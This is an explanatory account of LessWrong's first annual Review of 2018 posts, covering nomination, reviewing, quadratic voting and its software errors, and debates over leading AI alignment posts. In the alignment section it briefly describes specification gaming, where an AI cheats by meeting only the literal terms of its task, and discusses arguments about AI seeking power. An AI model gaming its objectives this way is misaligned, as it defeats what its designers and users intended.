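# LessWrong's First Annual Review: How the Site Ranked Its 2018 Posts

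## Why LessWrong reviewed its old posts, and how posts were nominated and reviewed

LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It officially relaunched in 2018 as "LessWrong 2.0", with new software and a paid team. A linked site, the Alignment Forum, hosts research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Its posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the points a post or user collects from those votes are called karma.

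Between November 2019 and January 2020, LessWrong held its first yearly Review. Experienced users nominated posts written in 2018, any user could review the nominated posts, and the experienced users then voted on them. Five people ran the site at the time: Raymond Arnold, Ben Pace, Oliver Habryka, Ruby Bloom and Jim Babcock. Arnold, whose username is Raemon, pushed the others to hold the Review that winter and made the public case for it in *The LessWrong 2018 Review* (2019).

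### What karma missed

Authors on LessWrong earned comments, votes and citations from other writers. Arnold thought these rewards were fine up to a point, but that votes and comments both encouraged clickbait and controversy. One organiser later said that upvotes go mostly to what is exciting, and comments to what people want to argue about. Comments were also biased against careful work, because a rigorous post leaves less to criticise, and criticising or extending it may take expertise that few readers have. A valuable post can therefore get very few replies. People also tended to forget posts once they left the front page.

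That last problem also meant people had no reason to improve a post after publishing it. Many good posts on the site open with a warning that the author is only thinking out loud. If such a post has become the best reference on its subject two years later, somebody should clean it up, but the karma system didn't reward that work.

The site's only honour above karma was a "curated" section, which the team picked by hand. Arnold did not consider this a high standard. The team curated posts that made a good point, and would have curated almost nothing if it had required them to be extremely well written, rigorous and useful. He wanted a higher level that a post could reach only after other people had scrutinised it and, most likely, its author had rewritten it at least once.

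Arnold used a model from an earlier strategy post by Habryka, which he quoted, about how physics builds on its own results. Physicists publish new ideas in journals, and the ideas that turn out to be important and true go into textbooks. The next generation reads those textbooks and builds on them in its own papers. Most of Arnold's work on the site had gone into the early stages of that pipeline, with features for brainstorming and half-formed ideas, and the Review was meant to be part of the late stages.

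Arnold did not want to copy academic peer review wholesale. He had heard the usual complaints that the work is thankless, the quality uneven and the politics strange. LessWrong posts are also an awkward mix of the empirical and the philosophical, and their truth or usefulness is often hard to check directly. The team disagreed about what sort of evaluation was even practical. Arnold was unsure whether to open the judging to a crowd or leave it to a few trusted people, and chose a mix of both. He was most confident that the posts should be old, because after a year one can ask whether an exciting idea has become a tool that people use. The plan came partly from a blog post arguing that the Oscars should go to films years after their release, preferably about a decade. LessWrong settled for a year because going back a decade would have reached the site's founding essays, and going back five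 years would have reached a period when little of interest was happening there.

Arnold gave the project three goals:

- better long-term incentives, feedback and rewards for authors
- a highly selective "Best of 2018", as a printed book and as an online sequence, for people who do not follow the site from day to day
- common knowledge of where the community stood on controversial posts

The third concerns disagreement among readers, which a karma total doesn't show. A post may have high karma because everyone agrees that it is true and important, or because it offers an exciting hypothesis that half the readers doubt. The only other gauge of disagreement was the comments, which come from a vocal minority. Arnold hoped that a vote, taken after a month of argument, would give later discussion a firmer starting point.

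### Nominations

The 430 users with at least 1,000 karma could nominate any of the more than 2,000 posts written on the site in 2018. Arnold asked nominators to describe how a post had been useful to them over the long term.

A few days after nominations closed, *LW Team Updates—December 2019* (2019) reported that 34 people had made 204 nominations, covering 98 posts by 49 authors. Of those posts, 74 had the two nominations needed to go forward. The final figures were 207 nominations and 75 qualifying posts, presumably because a few nominations came in late. Arnold had said in advance that he would set the threshold wherever it produced 50 to 100 contenders.

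The 34 people who nominated posts were about 8% of those eligible, and some nominated many. In *Good posts you might want to nominate in the 2018 Review* (2019), Pace wrote that he was on track to nominate around 30 posts, and he listed about 30 more in the hope that others would nominate them. If he did nominate that many, roughly one nomination in seven came from a single member of the team. A post needed two nominations to advance, so each of his choices needed only one other person's support. Arnold had hoped for more detailed nominations, but he reported in *reviewing the review* (2020) that most were fairly brief and that people saved their fuller thoughts for the next stage.

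Authors could withdraw their posts. They could also leave a post in but warn that they would have no time to revise it, which would make it less likely to get a prominent place in the book. The team wanted a nomination to feel like an invitation to the grown-ups' table, where hard scrutiny is a form of respect. No author withdrew a post, which suggests that they at least did not mind being nominated.

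### What a review was for

Any user could write a review, regardless of karma. A review was a comment with a special label. Its writer could edit it later, and the site showed it to people deciding how to vote. Arnold's announcement listed five questions for reviewers: how the post had been useful, how it connected to the broader intellectual landscape, whether it was "epistemically sound" (roughly, whether its reasoning and evidence held up), how the author could improve it, and what further work the reviewer would like to see.

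Pace turned this into more practical advice in *The Review Phase* (2019). The easiest kind of review was a report of personal experience. He quoted, as an example, a nominator who had listed how a post had changed their habits, including that they no longer shared passwords with close friends. Authors could review their own posts in the same way, even if only to say that they had never thought about the idea again. A more ambitious reviewer could write something like a good book review, presenting the author's view fairly, comparing it with other work on the subject and offering rival explanations. Or a reviewer could check one narrow claim that had a definite answer, without judging the rest of the post.

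Each of these helps other readers judge a post. That emphasis was partly a correction made during the review. The organisers first asked for opinions on whether a post belonged in the book, but after about a week they concluded that reviewers who set out to judge were writing less useful material than those who set out to inform.

### The timetable slips

The plan had three stages, one after another. In practice the second ran on until it covered the third.

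| | Announced in November 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | November 20 to December 1 | Closed at the start of December |
| Reviewing | December 1 to December 31 | Early December to January 19 |
| Condition for reaching the vote | At least one review | None: all 75 posts went to the vote |
| Voting | January 1 to January 7 | About January 8 to January 19 |

The organisers first extended the deadline to January 13, admitting that it had been "pretty silly" to expect much work from people who were travelling for the holidays. In the same update, they announced that reviewing and voting would overlap and end together. They later moved the end date to January 19. In his retrospective, Arnold gave two reasons for the overlap but warned that he could not remember all of them. The team still wanted more reviews and expected that people who came to vote would write some. It also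 wanted voters to be able to change their votes in response to reviews, and reviewers to be able to respond to the voting.

The rule that a post needed a review to reach the vote seems to have lapsed without an announcement. Pace's report of the results, *2018 Review* (2020), says that 75 posts were voted on and that "most" of them had at least one review, so some had none. The voting method also changed, from a planned rating out of ten to quadratic voting, in which each further vote for the same post takes more points.

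Letting reviews continue during voting may well have brought in more of them. There were 72 reviews when voting opened and 120 by the end, written by 39 users, so 40% of all reviews arrived in the last twelve days. But the team was also urging people to write reviews during that time, and a deadline was approaching, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from voters who stayed to write.

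Part of the first goal was to get authors to revise their work, and it is a little unclear how much the reviews did this. Pace wrote that many authors had updated their posts. A month later, Arnold knew of at least four people who had done so deliberately, two of them on the LessWrong team, including himself. He was reluctant to give the team's own updates much weight, but he added that lots of authors had reviewed their own posts and described their updated thinking in those reviews.

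### The shortage of reviewers

In January 2020, while voting was under way, the team asked for critics in *Please Critique Things for the Review!* (2020). LessWrong normally protects half-formed ideas from heavy criticism, but the team said it wanted criticism for the Review, in a professional tone and without ridicule or name-calling. It also said the Review would uphold the site's standards only as far as critics put in the effort.

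A user, Bendini, replied that the shortage of reviews was puzzling and concerning. Bloom answered that 32 people had so far written 82 reviews, 24 of them on their own posts, and that he did not think this was bad. Only about 130 of the 430 users with 1,000 karma looked at a post in any given week, so by his estimate 20 to 25% of the active ones had written a review. He would not have been puzzled by a fifth as many reviews, and even the optimists on the team had been ready to write all the reviews themselves.

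Both of them had a point, I would say, if the question is participation; as scrutiny the figures look thinner.

The 75 posts received 58 reviews, not counting self-reviews, and 18 of the 32 reviewers had reviewed their own work. The next 38 reviews added only seven new reviewers. Arnold later conceded that a small number of people had done most of the work.

Several users explained why they had held back from reviewing. One said that they would have to reread each post carefully before reviewing it, which ruled out most of the list, and that the whole process felt like work. Another felt a vague moral obligation to take part, but had already commented on the interesting posts in 2018 and had nothing to add. The organisers replied that they had only hoped for one to five reviews from each longtime user, on posts the user had a strong opinion about. They added that reviewers who had already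 commented could say whether they still stood by their comments, and pointed to Vanessa Kosoy, who had condensed a long exchange from the year before into one readable comment. These suggestions reduce the work but don't remove it, and Arnold nearly conceded the objection in his retrospective when he wrote that the strength of internet forums is "making intellectual work feel like play".

To encourage reviews, the team had set aside up to $2,000 for the best ones, as much as it offered to the top authors. One commenter estimated that, at 45 minutes a review, the pool came to about $40 an hour (the division actually gives about $33). The commenter thought the real value was lower, because more reviews were on the way and the judges were unlikely to pay by the hour, and expected the most common payout to be nothing. The organisers replied that they had meant the prize as a strong signal of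 how much reviewing mattered and how much recognition it would get, never as a wage. They allowed that paying reviewers directly might be better in future.

Bendini also gave a more basic explanation than pay. A typical LessWrong essay states one or two big ideas, then explains them and connects them to other things. It gives reviewers little evidence to examine, so they can only accept or attack the whole theory, which commenters had usually done when the post first came out. The organisers agreed that reviewing such essays was hard and took more than a month's work, but they also thought that much of the site's value lay in them. They suggested that a reviewer could set out the questions that would settle whether a post was right, without having to answer them. Their example was Eli Tyre's question "Has there been a memetic collapse?", which concerns an assumption about the decline of public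 reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, made in an essay.

This division of labour makes sense if someone then answers the questions. In February, Arnold still hoped someone would investigate Tyre's questions more thoroughly, but he did not think the site had offered good enough rewards for doing so.

One user rejected the project outright and said no changes would help. The user argued that being rational includes assessing ideas for yourself, and that relying on curators teaches bad habits. The user also saw no need for a committee, because useful posts get cited and citations make them easy to find. A defender of the Review replied that nobody has time to vet every post they refer to, so people trust the author, and a flawed post can collect citations that a few hours of checking would have prevented. The defender's example was *Eternity in Six Hours*, a paper on space colonisation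 linked to a much-repeated argument about the value of the far future. As far as the defender knew, few people had tried to check it systematically.

The reply works well against citations, which record that people used an idea but give little evidence of whether anyone tested it. It is a weaker defence of this Review, because nominations also recorded use and some posts reached the voters without any reviews.

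## How the vote worked and how far its ranking can be trusted

The vote had two steps, and the second was optional. Voters first sorted the 75 posts into five buckets: No, Neutral, Good, Important and Crucial. Every post started in Neutral, which counted as zero. The site's software then converted the buckets into quadratic votes, and voters who wanted finer control could adjust the numbers by hand within a budget of 500 points.

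The buckets offered three grades of approval and only one of disapproval. Arnold, writing as Raemon, explained in *Voting Phase UI* (2019) that when the team tested voting systems, it found only a few posts that it expected anyone to downvote much. Voters could express stronger objections in the second step.

The buckets also saved effort. When Pace proposed the system in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (2019), he estimated he could vote on all 75 posts in about 20 minutes. Arnold had needed closer to two hours of heavy work and feared that most people would find the voting too complicated. Complexity was still a concern two years later, when one of the organisers, in *do you want quadratic voting in the final voting phase*, leaned towards dropping the quadratic step.

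### What a vote cost

The first vote for a post used 1 point, the second used 2, and the nth used n. Casting n votes therefore used 1 + 2 + … + n points, or n(n+1)/2, which is about n²/2 when n is large. Negative votes were meant to use the same number of points as positive ones.

Pace's example was a voter who gives three posts 5, 8 and 1 votes. These take 15, 36 and 1 points, so the voter uses 52 points for 14 votes. The same 52 points would cover only 9 votes on a single post. A voter could give one post at most 31 votes, which took 496 points, because a 32nd would have raised the total to 528. One voter came close, casting 30 votes against "Realism about rationality".

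If every vote used the same amount of a voter's budget, voters would do best to spend it all on their favourite post. Because each extra vote for a post uses more of the budget than the last, voters eventually do better to give a first vote to another post. Voters who stop at 8 votes for one post and 5 for another show roughly how much more they value the first, which a plain ranking wouldn't show.

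A commenter showed why the exact rate at which the price of votes rises matters, after Pace had first thought that any rising price would do. When the nth vote costs n, people keep buying until n matches what a vote is worth to them, so their votes are proportional to how much they care. If the nth vote cost n squared, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes. Multiplying every price by the same number keeps votes proportional, as The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018) explains, because everyone then cuts back in the same proportion. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, say that only a quadratic total cost works this way, provided that what people will pay for a vote is proportional to what they would gain by changing the outcome.

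The Review might not have met that condition. The commenter who had explained the pricing pointed out that the vote would decide what went into a book, and that a post with enough votes was nearly certain to get in. Further votes for it would be wasted, so sensible voters would spend their points elsewhere and the most popular posts would score too low. The commenter's example was "Embedded Agency", a series on AI alignment. Its nominated post, "Embedded Agents", still came first, though the effect may have lowered its score.

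### An expert's doubts

The team had hoped to hear from Jameson Quinn, a voting-methods researcher whose *A Voting Theory Primer for Rationalists* (2018) was one of the 75 posts. His first reply was sceptical. He argued that the attractive mathematics of quadratic voting assumes that individuals vote strategically, but people mostly do so when there are factions. Factions coordinate their votes, and he thought quadratic voting resists this no better than other methods do, and possibly worse. He added that patches for this tend to create two new problems for each one they fix.

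Quinn was about 70% confident in each of these four points. He put the chance that quadratic voting was a bad idea at about 50%, but said it might still be worth trying because failure would do little harm here. Another commenter thought most forms of cheating were impossible in this vote, because the list of posts was fixed and voters' identities were known, so nobody could split a budget among fake accounts. The remaining form was vote trading, in which two people agree to support each other's favourites because each person's first votes for a post use less of the budget than later ones.

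Quinn later wrote that finding a better suggestion was harder than he had expected, and that this was "nearly the ideal use case for quadratic voting". The voters were engaged and "very nerdy", respected each other, and had few factions. The organisers wanted to build a community as much as to pick the best set of winners. The method was also new and had cool mathematics behind it.

This verdict is more favorable than the first, but much of it concerns whether people would enjoy the exercise, and only the shortage of factions bears directly on accuracy. Quinn also noted that nobody had defined the ideal set of winners. If 30% of voters love posts that the rest hate, those posts might deserve 30% of the places, or the places might go to posts that everyone accepts but nobody loves. The team added up the votes, which lets a devoted minority win unless enough others use their own votes to cancel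 its votes.

### Turnout and noise

Of the 430 eligible users, 59 (about 14%) voted. Turnout was about 45% when measured against the roughly 130 users who were active in a given week. The 45% figure may be slightly too high, because the team also emailed inactive users and some of them may have voted.

About 71% of voters' choices were neutral, and the median post got votes from 17 people. With so few votes per post, Pace estimates in *2018 Review*, moderate votes from two or three people, or a vote from one person with very strong feelings, could change a post's score by 10 to 15 points, enough to move it about 10 places. He thought that posts at the very top were unlikely to have ended up anywhere much different, and that the rest of the ranking was accurate to within about 10 places.

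Pace's estimate seems about right as a minimum. At his rate, a single voter who spent their whole budget on a post in the middle of the list could have moved it 20 or 30 places. The estimate also takes the 59 voters as given, but a different 59 from the same 430 might have disagreed with them by more than a few votes.

The noise matters most near the cut-off for the book. Pace planned at the time to include the top 25 to 30 posts, so an error of 10 places could change whether a post ranked between about 15th and 40th qualified.

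### Mistakes in the voting software

For the first half of the voting period, everyone saw the posts in the same order, starting with the least nominated. A user, gjm, noticed that the order never changed and warned that posts near the top would get more votes. Bloom investigated, and the team began shuffling the list separately for each user around January 13. Posts near the top had received 25 to 50% more voters according to a comment at the time, but 15 to 30% more according to the final report, perhaps because shuffling in the second half diluted the effect.

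More voters usually meant a higher score, because positive votes outnumbered negative ones by almost five to one. For a typical post, a 15 to 30% increase means three to five extra voters. By Pace's rule of thumb, that could move a post up 10 places, though people who vote on a post only because it is near the top of the page probably don't vote strongly. Pace thought the effect was small. Posts with only two nominations gained, and the earlier comment suggested that posts in the middle of the list were at a disadvantage, since the heavily nominated posts at the end got as many voters as those at the start.

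The second mistake was an off-by-one error in counting the points used by negative votes. The first negative vote on any post used no points, so a vote of −3 used 3 points when it should have used 6. Under the correct count, 18 voters had exceeded their point limit. The team weakened each of those voters' negative votes by one and left everyone else's unchanged. A few posts moved by one place in the ranking, and a smaller number by two or three.

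The page also let voters go over the 500-point budget. It only turned their running total red, and one ballot reached 10,000. The team had planned to scale down ballots that were slightly over. Scaling this one would have reduced most of its votes to zero, and the team could not tell what the voter would have wanted, so it threw the ballot out without looking at whose it was or which posts it favoured. One critic took this as a sign that the voting was broken and that people had not understood it. That seems a harsh conclusion to draw from one ballot, but 10,000 points is hard to explain if the voter understood the budget.

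### Getting more out of 500 points

After the results came out, a voter realised that they had voted inefficiently. Subtracting one from all of your votes, including the neutral ones, lowers every post's score by one point without changing the ranking. It can also use less of your voting budget, because the last vote on a favourite takes up a lot of it and a first negative vote takes up very little. You can then use what you save to gain more influence.

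A second commenter called the problem "far worse than that" and said that the best strategy was to bring your average vote as close to zero as possible. In the commenter's example, a voter gives five of 50 posts 10 votes each and ignores the rest, which uses 500 points. Lowering the vote on every post by one, including the ignored posts, uses only 450.

That example assumes that n votes use up n squared points, which was not the Review's rule. The table reworks the example under the actual rule and adds the same ballot for the actual list of 75 posts. We calculated the last two columns and all the figures for 75 posts ourselves.

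| Ballot | Cost if n votes cost n² | Cost under the Review's rule | Cost with the free negative vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 posts: five at 10, the rest at 0 | 500 | 275 | 275 |
| 50 posts: five at 9, the rest at −1 | 450 | 270 | 225 |
| 75 posts: five at 10, the rest at 0 | 500 | 275 | 275 |
| 75 posts: five at 9, the rest at −1 | 475 | 295 | 225 |

Under the intended rule, the trick saves almost nothing with 50 posts, and with 75 it costs more than it saves. Lowering five votes from 10 to 9 saves 50 points, but pushing the other 70 posts down to −1 costs 70. The trick saves more for voters who spread their support. A voter who gave 20 posts 6 votes each would cut the cost from 420 points to 355. The pricing error made the trick much more attractive because pushing a neutral post down to −1 was free. The later correction applied only to voters whose true costs exceeded 500.

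Few people seem to have used the trick, since there would otherwise have been far fewer neutral votes. The second commenter admitted to subtracting 2 from every vote the software had suggested, and doubted that anyone else had done the same. Another voter noticed the trick but ignored it, preferring to send the organisers a strong message about a few underrated posts. About ten people didn't use their full voting budget.

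Authors had a further temptation. They could not vote for their own posts, but they could help them by voting everyone else's down.

The proposed remedy was to adjust each ballot so that its average was zero before scaling it to fit the budget. An equivalent version would limit the spread of a person's votes, which stays the same when every vote drops by one. One participant objected that a positive vote should mean "I liked this post" and a negative one "I disliked this post", partly because this made the published vote charts easier to read, and that it would be confusing to gain points by shuffling numbers around. The reply was that voting methods often have to trade resistance to strategy against being easy to read, and that it is better to favour resistance, since strategic voting can leave results that are neither good nor intelligible. I think the objection is stronger for this vote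 because so few people were gaming the system.

### What the score measured

A neutral vote could mean that someone had read a post and thought it average, or that they had never opened it. The organisers told voters they didn't need to read everything and could vote weakly on posts they had only skimmed. A post might therefore have scored low because few voters had read it.

Each voter also gave each post a single number to cover several qualities. Raemon had expected voters to blur how useful a post was with how sound it was, and considered adding checkboxes for cases where the two differed. A commenter who tried rating all 75 posts almost always gave the same marks for importance and soundness. The commenter compared this to the dating site OkCupid, which had asked users to rate personality and attractiveness separately and found that the two ratings matched.

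Karma had been the obvious alternative for ranking the posts. One commenter on *2018 Review* calculated a correlation of 0.355 between karma and score, where 1 is a perfect match. Leaving out one outlier, "Affordance Widths", raised it to 0.425. Karma could therefore predict about 13% of the variation in scores, or about 18% without the outlier (the squares of the two correlations).

Karma and review votes were likely to correlate in any case. The qualities that earn karma also earn votes, and people vote on what they have read, which tends to be high-karma posts because those stay on the front page longer. The correlation looked reasonable up to about 150 karma and became unclear above that. One commenter saw weak evidence of a cascade, in which popular posts gain karma because they are already popular. Another suggested that the most popular posts may have inflated karma because, until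 June 2018, every karma vote counted at the voter's full strength. A third thought the correlation held throughout except for three extreme posts. With so few posts at the high end, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

Habryka took the weak correlation with karma as good news. After the next year's vote, he wrote in *2019 Review* (2021) that both years had shown little correlation, and that this was an important check on whether the Review was worth the effort. If the two rankings had matched, the Review would have added little information. But noise also weakens a correlation, so a random ranking would have passed this check easily. Voters produced a different ranking from karma, and whether it was better depends on how they judged.

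### "Affordance Widths"

"Affordance Widths" is about the room people have between doing too little of a behaviour and doing too much. It scored about −140, largely because of its author's reputation. No one could give a post much more than 30 negative votes, so at least five people must have voted strongly against it. Probably many more did, because every post also had at least five positive votes.

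Arnold thought the post's idea was basically true, but he would not have put the post in the book because he preferred at least 35 others. He could imagine it scoring below zero on its merits, but he doubted that voters who did not know the author would have given it −140. He expected any post by a similarly unpopular author to fare about as badly, even if its ideas were important. This reinforced his worry that the vote was ranking posts by prestige more than by truth or usefulness. Still, he thought that prestige mostly agreed with truth and usefulness on LessWrong, and that the outcome had mostly followed truth and usefulness.

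He had seen this coming while the team was designing the vote, and had let it happen. Everyone knew that the results would shape a book and bring prestige, so if the instructions had told people to judge only truth and usefulness, strategic voters would have gained an advantage over the conscientious ones who obeyed.

One person who had voted heavily against the post defended that decision in a comment on Arnold's retrospective. The voter considered the essay merely mediocre on its abstract merits, but had thought the question was whether it belonged in a "Best of 2018", all things considered. Knowing about the author changed how the voter read the essay, and the voter believed printing it would have sent a bad message to some of the people interested in the site. The voter offered to vote differently next time and suggested a separate process for raising such concerns. Arnold replied that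 the voter had done nothing wrong under the existing system, and that the system was badly designed.

I think both are right. A publisher has good reason to consider who wrote an essay, but a reader who wants to know whether its argument holds up needs a different measure. It is much harder to say how far reputation affected the other 74 posts. If it can lower a post's rank, it can presumably raise one too. Several of the site's best-known writers finished near the top, but they would have done so anyway if they had written the best posts.

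## Which posts ranked highest, and what reviewers said about AI alignment

Twenty of the 75 posts on the ballot were about AI. Six of them ranked in the top 16 (two posts tied for 15th), including first, second and fourth place. The last column of the table gives each post's rank based only on Alignment Forum users' votes, calculated from scores the team released after the results.

| Rank | Post | Author | About AI | Score | Rank among Alignment Forum users |
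|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embedded Agents | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | Yes | 209 | 1 |
| 2 | The Rocket Alignment Problem | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | 183 | 2 |
| 3 | Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization | Eliezer Yudkowsky | No | 133 | 3 |
| 4 | Arguments about fast takeoff | Paul Christiano | Yes | 98 | 4 |
| 5 | The Costly Coordination Mechanism of Common Knowledge | Ben Pace | No | 95 | 21 |
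| 6 | Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation | Abram Demski | Yes | 91 | 6 |
| 7 | Anti-social Punishment | Martin Sustrik | No | 90 | 14 |
| 8 | The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life | Scott Alexander | No | 89 | 6 |
| 9 | Babble | alkjash | No | 85 | 15 |
| 10 | The Loudest Alarm Is Probably False | orthonormal | No | 84 | 23 |
| 11 | The Intelligent Social Web | Valentine | No | 79 | 16 |
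| 12 | Prediction Markets: When Do They Work? | Zvi Mowshowitz | No | 77 | 23 |
| 13 | Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior | Rohin Shah | Yes | 76 | 5 |
| 14 | Is Science Slowing Down? | Scott Alexander | No | 75 | 17 |
| 15 | Robustness to Scale | Scott Garrabrant | Yes | 74 | 9 |
| 15 | A voting theory primer for rationalists | Jameson Quinn | No | 74 | 23 |

The top three posts scored well above the rest. Only 24 points separate fourth place from 15th, and the vote was noisy enough that the order within that range means little.

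Pace listed the top ten AI posts separately in *2018 Review*. The first six are in the table. The other four are "Paul's research agenda FAQ" (70 points), "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated" (65), "Specification gaming examples in AI" (64) and a survey of the year's alignment research by the user Larks (57). The list leaves out Katja Grace's "Will AI See Sudden Progress?", apparently by mistake. Its score of 64 should have tied it for ninth and moved Larks's survey down to 11th.

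### What the leading AI posts claim

"Embedded Agents" opens a series about a flaw in the standard models of an agent, which put the agent outside its environment, like somebody playing a video game. A real AI would be part of the world it reasons about, much smaller than that world, and able to alter itself. Shah wrote in his survey of the field, *AI alignment 2018 2019 review*, that researchers understand agents relatively well when they assume an agent is separate from its environment, and that the work gets much harder without that assumption.

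Demski and Garrabrant did this work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Yudkowsky defends MIRI's approach with an imagined conversation in a world where people want to reach the Moon but have no theory of how objects move in space. A researcher explains why she studies idealised cannonballs when nobody has a flight plan yet. One reviewer called the post a solid introduction to the intuitions behind MIRI's research but had reservations about the analogy.

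In "Arguments about fast takeoff", Christiano considers how abruptly AI will transform the world. He expects a "slow" takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That would still be far faster than any growth in history. His main reason is that somewhat weaker AI systems will have large effects before the most powerful ones arrive.

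"Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" revisits an old essay in which Yudkowsky used probability theory to describe what makes an explanation good. Demski argues that this account doesn't suit reasoners who lack the time to work out everything their beliefs imply. He draws on logical induction, a MIRI theory of reasoning with limited computing power, to explain why a detailed model of how something works can be useful even when a crude rule of thumb predicts better.

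Garrabrant's "Robustness to Scale" gives three tests for an AI alignment proposal. The proposal should still work if the AI turns out more capable than expected, if it turns out less capable, and if some parts of the system become much stronger than others.

Some authors reviewed their own posts. Victoria Krakovna, who keeps a list of "specification gaming" examples (cases where an AI cheats by meeting only the literal terms of its task), had been surprised by how widely people used it. The list had grown from 30 examples to 50, and she thought part of its appeal was that the examples are fun to read. Alex Turner was much more critical of his post, "Towards a New Impact Measure", which finished 62nd. He had spent much of the past year thinking about the mistakes he had made in explaining the idea, and was writing a new series to fix them.

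### Do coherence theorems predict goal-directed AI?

A coherence argument shows that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be led into a certain loss. Suppose somebody will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, an apple for a cherry, and a cherry for a banana. A trader can take them back to the fruit they started with and keep three pennies. In the best-known theorem in this area, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. They choose as though every outcome had a number and they were picking the option with the highest average, weighted by probability.

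Many LessWrong readers took the coherence theorems to mean that any sufficiently intelligent AI would pursue some goal and gather power and resources to reach it. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah accepted the theorems but denied that this follows. If an agent breaks the theorems' rules, some other strategy does better in at least one situation and never does worse. But obeying the rules hardly restricts what an agent does, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function.

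To construct the utility function, let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far, and a its next action. Set U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after h, and 0 if it would not. The agent then maximises U whatever it does. A commenter who had co-written a paper on the subject added that the utility has to stay at zero permanently after the first departure from this pattern, or the agent might depart once to collect more utility later. A robot with its motors wired to a random number generator also maximises such a function, but nobody would expect it to seize power so that it could keep moving at random.

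The construction works because U depends on the whole history. The circular trades are a pure loss for an agent that cares only about which fruit it holds, but not for one that likes trading. The theorem applies to either kind of preference and gives no reason to expect one over the other. Shah later made the same point by imagining a world that an AI could predict perfectly. The AI would have no use for probabilities, and the theorem would imply little more than that an agent choosing A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. It would be strange if that alone showed that AI is dangerous.

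Daniel Filan recommended the post for the book, although he placed himself in the camp that "freaks out" about goal-directedness. He thought the main argument was true, and important because it limits which arguments for worrying are valid. He objected mildly to the title, since some things people call coherence arguments, such as the claim that nobody will give away unlimited money for nothing, do imply some goal-direction. He also hoped that including the post would provoke his own camp into answering it. Filan and Shah both worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Shah said he had no part in the review, and Filan added that their many conversations had presumably influenced it.

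Vanessa Kosoy agreed with Shah's mathematics but disputed almost everything else in his post. She read Yudkowsky as claiming only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must maximise expected utility. The post, now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, suggests building an AI that fits the mathematics of expected utility without being goal-directed, and so without the usual dangers. Kosoy rejected this hope because she thought that protecting the world from somebody else's dangerous AI would take long, sophisticated plans, and that making such plans is goal-directed behaviour almost by definition.

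Shah conceded more than Kosoy had asked for. He doubted he had ever believed that researchers should do without goal-directed AI entirely, and said he certainly didn't believe it now. He also now thought that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it, was more likely to lead to general AI than he had assumed, and that this made goal-directed systems more likely. They still disagreed about planning. Shah's example was Google Maps, which finds good routes for people but doesn't try to acquire anything. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works inside a model its makers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would have to build its own model of the world and would learn in the process that resources are useful. She also thought that handing the plans to a human wouldn't help much, because someone who blindly follows a plan they can't understand is just an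 extension of the AI.

In the Review's best exchange, two critics and the author agreed on what he had proved, and he said publicly which of his wider views had changed.

People continued to argue about whether coherence arguments imply goal-directed behavior. While the Review was still running, Ronny Fernandez wrote in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that Shah's reasoning was technically sound but missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Filan found Fernandez's account of goal-directedness uncompelling, and Shah said he had already considered and rejected it in an earlier post. Grace (2021) then defended a weaker link in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, saying that the arguments describe a pressure towards goals. One reply to her was that a stronger pressure would not fill the gap Shah had found, because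 people still lacked a definition of goal-directedness that rules anything out.

Yudkowsky answered several years later, when the dispute resurfaced on Twitter. He thought Shah's objection failed entirely, because developers train AI systems in environments that grade results, and that training would weed out any system that enjoyed going round in circles. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had supplied the premise that Shah said was missing. The case for danger needs one argument that an AI will care about outcomes and another that a capable AI that cares about outcomes will seek power. Coherence theorems help only with the second. The commenter also thought that an AI probably would care about outcomes, citing current training methods that reward models for getting checkable results.

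The narrow claim has held up, and even a critic who called the title false and misleading agreed that the post makes a valid point. The hope Kosoy objected to has held up less well, because developers now deliberately train AI to achieve results over long tasks.

### Is there a clean theory of rationality?

Richard Ngo, who posts as ricraz, wrote "Realism about rationality" to name an attitude he had noticed on the site and distrusted. People with this attitude expect a simple, powerful theory of intelligence, something like the laws of physics. Ngo expected intelligence to be messier, and if he is right, researchers doing mathematical work like MIRI's have less to discover.

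Kosoy had debated Ngo before and stood by what she had said, but she used her review to build her position from the ground up. She first asked when to expect a field to be clean or messy, and noted that mathematics and fundamental physics are the cleanest. Elsewhere in the Review, she guessed that a theory of intelligence might contain a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence and a pile of increasingly complicated improvements that make it faster. She thought someone could describe the simple algorithm in about 20 pages if they could take algorithms for other natural problems as given. Shah agreed with most of Ngo's post and did not expect anyone to find one true algorithm for planning.

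One reviewer thought it was important for something like the post to exist, but now called it "not fit for purpose". The reviewer had argued at length with Shah and Demski in the comments, at least partly because they each took the title to mean something different. Shah thought the sceptical view was that a theory of rationality is about as real as the theory of liberalism, while Demski had a different comparison in mind. Another reviewer thought that the post attacked a straw man, and that people who saw it as the root of their disagreements about AI safety were probably mistaken.

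The voter who cast 30 votes against the post used 465 of their 500 points to do it. The user gjm wondered whether the voter had done this by accident, by putting a single post in the "No" bucket, ignoring the others, and letting the software turn that into an enormous vote. The organisers said this was impossible because the software never converted a "No" into anything stronger than −6, so the voter must have typed in the number.

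The post scored 25 and tied for 55th. Without one voter's −30, it would have scored 55 and tied for 31st. Another voter gave it +18.

"An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated" was the only post on the ballot that nobody voted against. Demski uses drawings to explain how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements so that a "troll", who chooses which proofs to reveal and in what order, can't push those probabilities up and down forever. The post belongs to the style of research that Ngo doubted, but readers can check its result and enjoy it without accepting a view about the future of the field.

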